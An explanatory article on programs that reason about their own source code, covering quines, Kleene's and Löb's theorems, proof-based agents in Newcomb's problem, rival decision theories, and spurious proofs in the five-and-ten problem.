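# Programs that reason about their own source code and about being selected

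## What is a program that knows its own source code?

A deterministic computer program always gives the same output for the same input. Its source code, the full text of the program, determines in advance what that output will be for a given input. The program still has to compute the output, and it can read its own source code while doing so. Suppose it derives what would follow from each output it might give, then returns the one with the best results. Its code allows only one of these outputs, and the program has access to that code while it considers the others. It is not obvious that this procedure makes sense, or what a program that followed it would do.

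A program knows its own source code, in the sense used here, if it holds the text as data or can compute it, and can process it like any other data. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and partly to mathematical logic, which supplied the tools. In 1931 Kurt Gödel constructed a sentence of arithmetic about its own provability. Stephen Kleene showed in 1938 that programs can refer to their own texts, and in 1955 Martin Löb established when a system of axioms can prove that a sentence is true if the system proves it.

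### How a program comes to hold its own text

The obvious way to put a text inside a program is to quote it, and here that fails. As *Programs as Diagrams* (2022) points out, a program of the form "print Q" is longer than Q, so it cannot print all of itself. The way round this is to store a template with a gap in it, and to fill the gap with a quoted copy of the template. Here is a version in the language Python:

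```
s = 's = {x}\nprint(s.format(x=repr(s)))'
print(s.format(x=repr(s)))
```

The first line stores a string named s, which contains a gap, marked {x}, and a code for a line break. The second line puts a quoted copy of the string into the gap and prints the result, which is the two lines above. Programs that print themselves are called quines, after the logician W. V. O. Quine. This example is a shortened version of one that Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Quine* credits to Nate Soares.

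A program can do more with its own text than print it. If we change "print(…)" to "print(len(…))" in both lines, the program assembles its own text and prints its length, 78 characters. Any other operation on text could replace "len", including a search for proofs about what the program does when it runs.

By Kleene's recursion theorem, programs in every general-purpose programming language can use their own source code. As *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation* (Fenner, 2024) states it, for any task A that needs two inputs, the text of a program and some further data w, there is a program R that, given only w, does what A would do with R's own text and w. So a programmer can write "my own source code" anywhere in the description of a program, and some real program will match that description.

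The proof builds R explicitly. Let F be a program that reads the text of any program M and writes out a new program. The new program first runs M on M's own text, calls the result r, and then performs A on r and w. When F reads its own text, the program it writes out is R. R therefore begins by running F on F's text, which produces the text of R. So r is R's own source code, and R then performs A on r and w. R computes its source code in the first part of its run and, as Fenner stresses, does not start with it in memory.

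In an equivalent version, for any mechanical way of turning program texts into other program texts, some program behaves exactly as its transformed version does, though the two texts may differ. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* (2025) illustrates this by numbering all programs and adding 1 to each number. No number equals its successor, but some program on the list behaves the same as the next one.

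The theorem has a wide range of consequences. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) uses it to derive a program that prints 1 if its input is its own text and 0 otherwise. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to obtain John von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton, a machine that builds a copy of itself from a description. Self-reference does not require an infinite regress, as readers often suspect, in which the program contains a copy that contains a copy and so on. *Machine Self-Reference* illustrates this with a robot with a transparent front that stands before a mirror and copies its visible mechanism onto a board. The robot does not have to contain a complete model of itself, because the copy is outside it, on the board. Likewise, a quine contains instructions for producing its text, and the complete text appears only when those instructions run.

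A program can also come to hold its own source without anyone setting this up, as a side effect of the language it uses. A one-gigabyte program might be more compact if most of it is written in a custom language suited to its task. The computer cannot run that language directly, so the program must include an interpreter (a routine that reads instructions in the custom language and carries them out) along with the text to be interpreted. That text is already in memory as data, because the interpreter has to read it. If the interpreter takes up 100 kilobytes, the program has all but one ten-thousandth of its source code available at run time. The custom text can include a copy of the interpreter's text for another 100 kilobytes, which lets the program put together its complete source.

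This relies on two assumptions. First, the custom language has an instruction that lets the running code read the stored text, which an interpreter doesn't have to provide. Second, some part of the code treats that text as the program's own source, since having it in memory is not enough. Neither condition seems demanding across a very large number of programs, but a program that contains an interpreter doesn't have to meet either.

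A third way for a program to know its own source code is to learn it. In *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025) constructed a program that repeatedly guesses its own source code, with only its earlier guesses as evidence. The early guesses are almost always wrong, but they still show how the program guesses, and it eventually converges on the right text. Chandra, Liu and colleagues compare a quine to someone born with the knowledge, and their program to someone who acquires it from experience. The quine's kind of knowledge is the relevant one for the arguments about proof, because a proof about a program has to start from its exact text.

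A program that has its exact source code does not automatically know what it will do. If it runs a copy of itself to find out, the copy runs another copy, and so on forever. Fenner gives an exercise about a program whose only instruction is to run itself on the input it received, and which never finishes for this reason. To learn something about its own output, a program therefore needs a shortcut, and most of the theory uses proof.

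### Proofs, soundness and conditionals

A proof system is a fixed set of axioms and rules for deriving statements from them. The standard example is Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, in which one can prove that 2 + 2 = 4. Peano arithmetic can also prove statements about programs, because programs and proofs are strings of symbols, and Gödel showed how to code strings as numbers. Under such a coding, "this program prints 0" becomes a very long statement of arithmetic. Proofs can be checked mechanically, so a program can go through all strings in order and stop at the first one that encodes a proof of a given statement. From here on, S stands for whichever proof system a program uses.

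S is sound if it proves only true statements; a system that proved 1 + 2 = 5 would be unsound. S is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, such as "this program prints 0" and "this program does not print 0". Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can be unsound, as an example of Fenner's shows. In it, a program R searches for a proof in S that R itself runs forever, and halts if it finds one. If S proved that R runs forever, R would find the proof and halt, so S would have proved something false. So if S is sound, there is no such proof, and R does run forever. A sound S therefore cannot prove every true statement, which is Gödel's incompleteness theorem in brief. Adding the false axiom "R halts" to S gives a system that is unsound but still consistent, because S cannot prove that R runs forever.

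The philosopher Graham Priest notes in an essay in Inference (2021) that in standard mathematics, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so the conditional is true whenever A is false, whatever B is. For a program that prints 0, "if this program prints 1, then 7 is even" and "if this program prints 1, then 7 is odd" are both true, though the printing has nothing to do with the number 7. This is a problem for a program that compares its options by proving conditionals about them, because every conditional that begins with an option it doesn't take is true.

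Everything also follows from a contradiction, which logicians call explosion. Suppose S proves both "7 is odd" and "7 is not odd". From the first statement, S can prove "7 is odd, or 1 + 2 = 5". The second statement rules out "7 is odd", so S can conclude that 1 + 2 = 5. The same argument works for any other statement, so an inconsistent S would prove, for each possible output, that it is the best one.

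### Löb's theorem

Anyone who relies on S presumably believes that S is sound. One might hope that S could prove this about itself, if only for simple statements. Yudkowsky (2020), in *(The Cartoon Guide to) Löb's Theorem*, uses the example "if S proves 1 + 2 = 5, then 1 + 2 = 5". This is surely harmless, and if S is sound it is true. Löb's theorem says that S can prove it only if S also proves 1 + 2 = 5. In general:

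If S proves "if P is provable, then P", then S already proves P.

Here "provable" means provable in S, and □P is the statement that P is provable. The proof relies on three facts about any reasonably strong system. First, if S proves A, it also proves □A. Second, S can derive □B from □(A → B) and □A. Third, S can prove the first fact about itself, so it proves that □A implies □□A.

1. Construct a sentence L that amounts to "if L is provable, then P". The quine trick does this, with a sentence that contains a recipe for its own text.
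2. S proves that L implies (□L → P). By the first two facts, S also proves that □L implies (□□L → □P).
3. By the third fact, □L implies □□L. Combining this with step 2, S proves that □L implies □P.
4. The hypothesis of the theorem is that S proves □P → P. So S proves that □L implies P.
5. But "□L implies P" is just what L says. So S proves L.
6. Since S proves L, S proves □L. With step 4, S proves P.

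The argument resembles a well-known fallacy. Yudkowsky compares L with the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists", from which one can apparently deduce that Santa Claus exists. The two arguments differ at step 4. If L referred to truth instead of provability, the step from "P is true" to P would always be valid, so the reasoning would establish any P. With provability, the step from "P is provable" to P is the theorem's hypothesis, which does not hold in S for most statements.

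Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem, as nLab's *Löb's theorem* shows. Let P be a falsehood such as 0 = 1. Then "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", meaning that S is consistent. If S proves this, then by Löb's theorem it also proves 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency.

Löb's theorem implies that a program that searches for proofs in S cannot find a proof of the general principle that what S proves is true. But the theorem also sometimes yields a proof where there seemed to be nothing to start from. Suppose a program looks through all proofs in S for one that shows that the program prints 1, and prints 1 if it finds it. The program does find such a proof, though it might seem that it could just as well search forever. S can prove, from the program's text, that if "this program prints 1"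 is provable, then the program prints 1. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves that the program prints 1. This is a programmer's version of the puzzle that led Löb to his result. The logician Leon Henkin had asked whether a sentence that asserts its own provability is provable, and Löb showed that it is.

Priest objects to the standard account. He argues that every instance of "if P is provable, then P" is true of a sound system, so a good axiom system for arithmetic should prove them all. Some systems do. They contain contradictions, but they lack the rule of explosion, so the contradictions do not make every statement provable, and Löb's proof fails in them. However, they have to do without modus ponens, the rule that lets one infer B from A and "if A then B". That seems a serious loss for a program that has to get from "if I print 1, such and such follows" to a decision. The arguments about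 programs that choose by proof also generally assume classical logic.

### What no program can deduce about all others

A program that can prove things about its own text can try to do the same for other programs. The halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes, limits how far this can go. Suppose a program D takes any program text and any input and correctly reports what the output will be, or that there will be none. By Kleene's theorem, there is a program R that obtains its own text and runs D to predict its own output on the current input. If D reports that the output will be 0, R prints 1; if D reports anything else, R prints 0. Either way, D is wrong about R, so no such D exists. Rice's theorem extends the result from outputs to every non-trivial property of what programs do.

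The argument shows that no single method works for all programs, but one may still work for most of the programs we care about. If a program halts, we can always run it until it stops and turn the finished run into a proof in S of what it output. But we have no general way to tell beforehand whether it will stop. The same difficulty arises with time limits. If R has enough time to run D to the end and then do the opposite, D fails again, so a predictor that is right about every program of a certain speed has to be slower than some of them.

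Fenner also proves a version of Kleene's theorem for pairs, in which each of two programs has the other's text as well as its own. If each runs the other to see what it will do, neither finishes, for the same reason that the program that runs itself never finishes. It may still be possible to prove what each program will do without running it.

These tools apply to two situations. In the first, something in the world depends on a program's output, and the program has to decide what to return by reasoning about what each output would imply. For example, a being may have read the program's source code and filled some boxes with money based on what it read. In the second, a search selects a program from many candidates. Someone might run an enormous number of programs against each other at the board game Go and keep one of the winners. A program's output then affects the world only if the search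 picks that program.

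## How can a program whose output is fixed affect anything?

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), Vladimir Slepnev posed this question using two programs. The first, agent(), returns a number that stands for an action. The second, world(), calls agent() and returns another number, the utility, which measures how good the result is. Both programs are deterministic and take no input. Since agent() can read the source code of both, it has all the information that determines what world() will return. Slepnev wanted a single agent() that would get high utility from many different world programs, including ones its programmer had never seen.

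His agent works like this:

1. Go through all proofs in S up to some maximum length.
2. Record every conclusion of the form "if agent() = a, then world() = u", where a is one of the allowed outputs and u is any number.
3. At the end, take the recorded conclusion with the largest u and return its a.

A program that picks its output by searching for proofs of what each possible output would imply is a proof-based agent.

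### Newcomb's problem in code

The usual test case is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A person can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one that holds $1,000. A predictor with a good record has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the person would take only that box. Otherwise, the predictor left the box empty.

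In Slepnev's version the predictor makes no mistakes, because she simply runs the agent. This is his program in slightly adapted notation:

```
def world():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The only allowed outputs are 1, which means taking only the opaque box, and 2, which means taking both. The line that sets box2 is the prediction, and the last line is the choice.

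Two proofs are easy to find. If agent() = 2, the opaque box gets 0 and the last line adds 1,000, so world() = 1,000. If agent() = 1, the opaque box gets 1,000,000 and the last line adds nothing, so world() = 1,000,000. Neither proof depends on how agent() works, so both are short, and the search finds them unless the maximum length is tiny.

It is less obvious that agent() then returns 1, since the search might also find another conclusion with a larger u. But suppose agent() returned 2. Then the largest recorded u would belong to output 2, and it would be at least 1,000,000, because the agent has already recorded 1,000,000 for output 1. So S would prove "if agent() = 2, then world() = u" for some u of at least 1,000,000. Since S is sound and agent() = 2, world() would return that u. But the code returns only 1,000 when agent() returns 2, which is a contradiction. So agent() returns 1, and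 world() returns 1,000,000.

Given the agent's source code, "agent() = 2" is as false as "1 + 2 = 5", so one of the two conditionals starts from an impossibility. The other has a true first half only because the agent acts on it. If S is sound, the agent does not find a proof that agent() is not 2, at least not one short enough to leave room for a few more lines. Those lines would yield "if agent() = 2, then world() = 1,000,000,000". The agent would then return 2, and S would have proved something false. The record of the agent's finished run does prove that agent() is not 2, but it contains the whole search and is much longer than any proof the search looks at.

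Slepnev concluded that this gives a workable meaning to "could". A deterministic program with complete information can compare two outputs, only one of which is possible, without running into the contradiction. He admitted that the procedure is unusable in practice, because the number of proofs grows exponentially with their length. The argument above guarantees only that the conditional about the chosen output is correct. Conditionals about other outputs can be valid but misleading, which causes problems for some versions of the algorithm.

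### Finding out where the output matters

A commenter asked Slepnev what this adds to the much simpler method of replacing every agent() in world() with 1, running the result, doing the same with 2, and comparing. It adds nothing for the program above, but it makes a difference when world() contains the agent in a form that a search for its name would miss.

Vladimir Nesov (2010), in *Controlling Constant Programs*, gave the standard example. A constant program is one that takes no input, so that its text alone fixes its output. He changed one word in the program for Newcomb's problem:

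```
def world2():
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

Here agent2() is the predictor's own program. It returns the same output as agent(), but their source code may look completely different. The simpler method now varies only the call in the last line. If agent2() returns 1, outputs 1 and 2 seem to yield 1,000,000 and 1,001,000; if it returns 2, they seem to yield 0 and 1,000. Output 2 looks better by 1,000 in both cases. A program that relied on this comparison would return 2, so agent2() would also return 2 and world2() would return 1,000. The comparison is wrong because two of its four figures (1,001,000 and 0) come from cases where agent() and agent2() return different outputs, which cannot happen.

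In a third version, the program has an explicit input called "action", and someone passes the agent's output to it:

```
def world3(action):
    box1 = 1000
    box2 = 0 if agent2() == 2 else 1000000
    return box2 + (box1 if action == 2 else 0)
```

Nesov thinks this apparent clarification does harm, although people normally state a decision problem by giving the result as a function of the choice. It draws attention to one place where the agent's output matters and away from the other, which matters just as much. He proposes putting agent() back in as the action. The combined program, world3(agent()), is equivalent to world2(), and the agent has to work out what depends on its output. One could also replace the last call with another equivalent program, so that the agent's own text appears nowhere. If S proves within the maximum length that all these programs return the same output, the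 proof-based agent still finds the same two conditionals and returns 1.

That condition is demanding, because by Rice's theorem no general method can tell whether two programs behave alike. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) discusses this difficulty for a rival approach, which represents the world as a diagram with a single node for the agent's algorithm. Whoever draws the diagram has to recognise every copy of the algorithm, even one written in a different programming language, and handle programs that do what the agent does only 80% of the time. Searching for proofs spares the designer this work, because a proof that the world yields 1,000,000 if the agent returns 1 must establish where the agent's output matters. The proof search has to do the work instead, and if the proof is too long, the agent misses the connection.

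### The objection that everything is already settled

Since world2() takes no input, its source code determines what it returns before agent() starts. The agent may therefore seem to have nothing left to decide.

Nesov replies that an output can be fixed without the agent knowing it. The agent knows some facts about world2() and can derive others, but usually not the final result. It normally can't derive "agent() = 1" either, but it can make this statement true by returning 1. If it has proved "if agent() = 1, then world2() = 1,000,000", returning 1 also determines what world2() returns. Nesov calls the two conditionals together a "moral argument" for output 1, because proving them justifies the agent in returning 1.

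The objection does not seem to be a reason to skip the computation, since the output of world2() depends partly on what agent() computes. But the agent controls that output only in a weak sense. It doesn't change the result from one value to another, and world2() was always going to return 1,000,000. If control required a second result that was really possible, no deterministic program would control anything, even the ordinary effects of its output, so this would not be a special problem for programs that face predictors.

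### Causing, indicating and logical control

The last line of world2() uses the output of agent() after the agent has produced it, so the agent affects that line by ordinary causation. The predictor may have run agent2() the day before, so nothing that agent() does today causes the output of agent2(). But if S proves that agent() and agent2() return the same output, it also proves that the opaque box is full if agent() = 1 and empty if agent() = 2. The agent then has logical control over the contents of the box, meaning that they provably depend on its output, whether or not that output causes them.

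In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) give the example of two working calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both compute 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, so will the other, though no signal passes between them. They call this "subjunctive dependence" because both displays depend on the same computation. If a scribe writes down what the Paris calculator shows, his note also subjunctively depends on that calculator, and they regard causation as a special case of this dependence. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are merely correlated, because the one in Tokyo would still be pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

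An action can be good evidence of an outcome without giving any control over it. In the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, an imaginary lesion makes people love smoking and also tends to give them lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Someone who starts to smoke has evidence that she is more likely to get cancer, but refraining would not have lowered her risk.

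In the program model, an agent has logical control over a result only if S proves different results for different outputs. S proves "if agent() = 1, then 2 + 2 = 4", but it proves the same thing for output 2, so the agent has no control over the sum. The definition must also limit which proofs count, because a long enough proof establishes that agent() = 1, and then anything follows from "agent() = 2". Logical control therefore depends on which proofs fall within that limit, as well as on the two programs.

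### What three decision theories recommend

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act that causes the best results on average. Under evidential decision theory, it should choose the act it would most like to learn it had chosen. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares defend, it should treat its choice as the output of a fixed mathematical function and pick the output that gives the best results, assuming that everything that depends on the function changes with that output.

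Take Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 99% of the time:

- For a causal decision theorist, the contents of the opaque box are beyond her influence. If p is the probability that it is full, taking it alone is worth p × $1,000,000 on average, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. This holds for every p, so she takes both.
- For an evidential decision theorist, taking one box is strong evidence that it is full. One box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and both are worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one.
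- A functional decision theorist gets the same figures as the evidential one, but on the ground that the prediction depends on the function that she is computing. She also takes one.

Evidential and functional decision theory disagree about the smoking lesion problem. Smoking is evidence of having the lesion, so an evidential decision theorist refrains, at least on the standard version of the theory. A functional decision theorist smokes, because the lesion contains no model of her reasoning. A variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes also tests all three theories. The predictor fills the second box if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full.

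| Problem | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | both boxes | one box | one box |
| Smoking lesion | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Transparent boxes, both full | both boxes | both boxes | one box |

The usual defence of taking both boxes is that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people, and that taking one box is the same mistake as giving up smoking because of the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that even a causal decision theorist treats the two cases differently when she has time to prepare. Before the predictor examines her, she would gladly sign a contract to take one box, because it would affect the predictor's model of her. She would see no point in a contract never to smoke, which would have no similar effect.

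The contrast between causal and functional reasoning also appears within the program model. *Difference between CDT and ADT/UDT as constant programs* (2012) splits an agent into a part that runs other programs for a limited number of steps and a part that looks for proofs that two programs return the same output. A causal agent has only the first part. When it tries to run agent2(), which is in effect a copy of itself, the regress uses up its steps, so it has to treat agent2() as an unknown. Output 2 then looks better by 1,000 whatever agent2() returns. An agent with both parts can prove that agent2() = agent(), and it returns 1. The two kinds of agent differ only if the predictor runs the copy under another name. In Slepnev's original program, both lines call agent() by name, so the causal agent treats both calls as its own output and also returns 1.

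Evidential reasoning has a different problem here. It requires the probability of each result given that the agent returns 2. If the agent is certain that it will return 1, then "agent() = 2" has probability zero, and probabilities conditional on it are undefined under the usual definition. Soares and Fallenstein point out that making the agent slightly uncertain does not solve this. If it would return 2 only after a cosmic ray had damaged its hardware, then returning 2 is evidence of damage, and that damage is irrelevant to whether 2 is a good output.

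### From single outputs to whole policies

So far agent() has had no input, but most agents observe something before they act. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) had already proposed a way to handle input, which became known as updateless decision theory. Dai's program receives an input x and considers all the world programs that its designer cares about, including those that x seems to rule out. It works out how they would run if it returned each possible output on x.

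His example is a bet known as counterfactual mugging. A program has $100, and a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, she asks the program for the $100. On tails, she pays it $10,000 if she predicts that it would have handed over the money on heads. Once the coin has come up heads, a program that considers only that case keeps its money. Dai's program counts both cases. If its output on heads is "give", it ends up with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails (assuming a perfect predictor), an average of $5,050. If it refuses, it has $100 either way, so it gives the money.

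This version still chooses the output for one input at a time, which sometimes fails. Suppose a world program runs the agent once on input 1 and once on input 2, and the agent can return A or B each time. The agent scores 10 if the two outputs differ and 0 if they are the same. On either input, neither output is better unless the agent has settled what it returns on the other. An agent that breaks the tie alphabetically returns A both times and scores 0. It would do better to compare complete tables that list an output for each input. Two of the four possible tables score 10, and once the agent has picked one of these, it only has to look up its input. Dai made this change in February 2010, in a post called *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*.

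Such a table is called a policy. Soares and Fallenstein argue that choosing policies can never do worse than choosing outputs one by one, because any way of choosing outputs follows some policy, and the best policy is at least as good as that one. The comparison assumes that we measure success before the input arrives, averaged over everything that might happen.

Blackmail is one example. A researcher can predict what a wealthy trading program will do from its source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the program $150 million each unless the program pays him $100 million, but he will release it only if he is confident of being paid. A program that waits to see what happens and then picks the cheaper option will pay, so the researcher releases the virus. A program with a policy of refusing loses nothing, because the researcher doesn't attack it. A proof-based agent can find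 this policy by going through the possible results from best to worst (0, -100 and -150) and returning the first policy that provably leads to one of them. It returns refusing, which provably leads to 0.

### Objections from philosophers

Most academic decision theorists have not accepted any of this. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains why he advised a journal to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for major revisions (the editors rejected the paper). Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you pay him $1, just once, and he is very good at predicting people but not infallible. Functional decision theory tells you to refuse, because people who refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz finds this insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be. He grants that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises.

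*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) gives a harsher example. You must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it. A long-dead predictor left a note explaining that she put the bomb in Left because a simulation of you chose Right. She would have left Left empty if she had predicted that you would take it, and she errs only once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends Left. MacAskill thinks this violates a minimal requirement on any decision theory, which is that it should recommend the option that is better for you when you know for certain what each option will bring.

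Abram Demski, a researcher who had commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, replied using the odds given in the case. A policy of taking Right always costs $100. A policy of taking Left costs nothing except in one case out of a trillion trillion, so it is better on average unless burning to death is worse than losing 10^26 dollars. On this view, someone who complains about the bomb is like a gambler who made an excellent bet, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. Another commenter asked what the simulation saw. If it saw an empty Left box, a policy can be to take Left when the box is empty and Right when it holds a bomb. The case is a problem only if the simulation also saw a bomb. But then you can't tell whether you are the simulation, and Left is the better choice if you care equally about the simulation and the real person. The commenter conceded that a person who cares only about herself,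 whichever of the two she is, could reasonably take Right. Updateless decision theory can't represent that preference, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as "me".

Yudkowsky and Soares rely most on the claim that functional decision theorists end up with more of what they want. Both critics answer that this depends on which people we compare, since those who would refuse to pay do better among a blackmailer's potential targets but worse among people already being blackmailed. Schwarz adds a case in which the functional decision theorist does worse over her whole life. Having children would make her miserable, but her father faced the same choice and used the same theory, so if the theory advised against children, she would probably not exist. She values existing, so she has children and is miserable. He also suggests that we could build agents that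 resist blackmail by keeping causal decision theory and giving them some pride, so that they would rather ruin the blackmailer than pay.

MacAskill proposes using causal decision theory to evaluate acts, characters, rules and everything else separately. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even though the right kind of agent to be is one that refuses. A programmer chooses the agent rather than the act, so on this proposal too she should usually write a program that refuses. Causal and updateless decision theory still lead to different choices when someone has already made the prediction. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program that follows causal decision theory and can rewrite itself after a blackmailer has copied its original code. It doesn't, because it treats the blackmailer's copy as beyond its influence. If it followed updateless decision theory, it would rewrite itself,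 since the copy would reach the same conclusion.

Other objections concern the idea that a predictor "runs the same algorithm" as the agent. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours does not. It may be computing the negative of each sum, or people in that country may simply write positive numbers with a minus sign. He thinks no further fact settles which description is right, so what functional decision theory recommends is also indeterminate. This problem does not arise in the program model, because agent() and agent2() are both texts, and S either proves that they return the same output or does not. But it returns when someone has to supply a program that describes the physical world. Dai listed how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs as an open problem. Demski answered that anyone who thinks suffering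 depends on which computations a brain performs already needs there to be facts about which computations a physical system performs.

MacAskill also observes that most predictors would not run anyone's algorithm. A predictor might just know that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Functional decision theory then seems to recommend taking both, even though the appeal of taking one box never depended on how the predictor works. Demski was willing to accept this result for such weak predictors. A proof-based agent would also take both boxes. If the world program filled the box according to a table of nationalities, the agent could prove that output 2 yields 1,000 more than output 1, so it would return 2.

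The most important objection for programs concerns impossible suppositions. If the decision function returns "one box", it is mathematically impossible for it to return "two boxes", yet functional decision theory requires the agent to consider what would happen if it did. Schwarz notes that when mathematicians suppose something impossible, they accept whatever follows from it, including contradictions. By that standard, if the function returned "two boxes", the opaque box would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of their theory. They consider the problem technical rather than philosophical, since mathematicians reason sensibly about unproved conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory. The comparison is imperfect, because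 a mathematician who finds the contradiction drops the conjecture, whereas an agent has to compare its options even when it could work out which of them are impossible.

Slepnev's agent collects ordinary proofs and returns an output before it has proved any output impossible, so it never has to imagine a world in which arithmetic is different. This is enough for Newcomb's problem, but the method depends on which proofs the agent finds and when it stops looking. If it stops too early, it may act on a valid proof that its best option is worthless.

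## Why can it prove false things about the options it does not take?

Suppose a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and all that counts is how much money it gets. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use this choice, known as the five-and-ten problem, to show how a proof-based agent can go wrong where nothing seems difficult. Their world program pays out whatever the agent takes:

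```
def world():
    if agent() == 10: return 10
    if agent() == 5: return 5
```

Their agent() works like this:

1. For a long but limited time, search for proofs in S of sentences of the form "if agent() = 5, then world() = x, and if agent() = 10, then world() = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If a proof turns up in which x is greater than y, return 5.
3. Otherwise, return 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent returns 5. It finds a proof that it gets $0 if it takes the $10, so it takes the $5. One would instead expect the search to fail and the agent to return 10.

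The sentence "if it takes the $10, it gets $0" is true in standard logic only because the agent doesn't take the $10, even though it is false in the everyday sense, since the world program pays $10 to anyone who takes the $10. Demski and Garrabrant call a valid proof of such a misleading conditional a spurious proof.

### The derivation from Löb's theorem

Let P be the sentence "if agent() = 5, then world() = 5, and if agent() = 10, then world() = 0".

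1. Suppose S proves P. Then the agent finds a proof in which x is greater than y, so it returns 5.
2. If agent() = 5, then world() = 5, by the text of world(). So the first half of P is true.
3. If agent() = 5, then agent() is not 10. So "if agent() = 10, then world() = 0" starts from a falsehood, and the second half of P is true as well.
4. Steps 1 to 3 show that if P is provable, then P. They use only the source code of the two programs, so S can carry them out too.
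5. By Löb's theorem, S proves P.
6. The agent finds a proof and returns 5.

This argument works without assuming that the agent will return 5, and S has proved nothing false. Step 1 leaves out the time limit, since a proof might exist but be too long to find. With a limit, the argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length, which is why the search has to be long enough. Further thought doesn't help the agent. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the error is stable, because an agent that never takes the $10 gets no feedback that could correct its low estimate of that option.

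*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the mistake to a simpler case. An agent can drink a coffee (utility 1) or kill itself (utility -100), and it follows the rule "if I can prove that I will kill myself, I do it; otherwise I drink the coffee". By Löb's theorem, it finds the proof and kills itself. The rule has the same structure as the program that prints 1 if it finds a proof that it prints 1. A proof that an agent will do something is no reason to do it, but the five-and-ten agent in effect treats it as one. It can turn a proof that it takes the $5 into a proof of P in a few lines, and then it takes the $5.

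### Which agents make the mistake

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by using an agent in which a proof can only lead to 5, and 10 is the default. If we swapped the two, the same derivation would give a spurious proof that the $5 is worthless, and the agent would make the right choice for a bad reason. A fairer agent would accept a proof of any sentence of this form and return whichever output is better according to that sentence. Its output would depend on the order in which it looks at proofs.

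*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects to step 1 because, even if P is provable, an agent of the fairer type might first find a proof that favours the $10, stop there and return 10. To carry out step 1, S would have to show that no such proof comes earlier, and it usually can't. The post accepts that the step holds for an agent that looks only for P, but considers this uninteresting because such an agent was bound to take the $5 from the start. The objection seems right about the fairer agent, but it doesn't apply to the code above, which acts on any sentence that favours the $5 and ignores all those that favour the $10. For that code, step 1 holds whatever order the proofs come in.

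Benson-Tilsen (2014) had already made the assumption explicit in *UDT with Known Search Order*. He marks the two lines of his derivation that go from "there is a proof" to "the agent finds this proof", and notes that they can't always hold. If they did, the same reasoning would also prove that the agent takes the $10, and S would be inconsistent. The lines hold if the agent knows enough about its own search order.

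He then works out what such an agent does. It can find out at once whether S proves a given statement. For each action, it tests the possible utilities in a fixed order and stores the first one for which S proves "if I take this action, I get this utility". Then it takes the action with the highest stored utility. Suppose the possible utilities are 0, 5 and 10, and the agent tests 0 first for the $10 bill and 5 first for the $5 bill. If S proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, S would also prove every conditional about taking it. The agent would then store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So if S proves that the agent doesn't take the $10, it doesn't. By Löb's theorem, S does prove that the agent doesn't take the $10, so the agent ends up with $5.

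The argument fails if the agent tests 10 first for the $10 bill. A proof that it doesn't take the $10 would then lead it to store 10 and take the $10, so no such proof exists if S is sound. Benson-Tilsen's theorem covers every other order too, and only the utility that the agent tests first for each bill matters. If ties go to the $10, the agent takes the $5 in two of the nine combinations, when it tests 0 first for the $10 and either 5 or 10 first for the $5.

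So the five-and-ten problem doesn't affect every agent that uses proof search. Slepnev's 2010 agent, which takes the action with the largest utility it finds, avoids the problem for the same reason as the agent that tests 10 first.

### A malicious supplier of proofs

Choosing a sensible search order does not protect an agent when another program does the searching. Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012) describes an agent that fails this way. The agent receives a text from a program called supplier() and checks whether it is a valid proof that some action is the best one. If it is, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it tackles the problem by its own means. The world program returns 5 if the agent outputs 1, and 10 if it outputs anything else.

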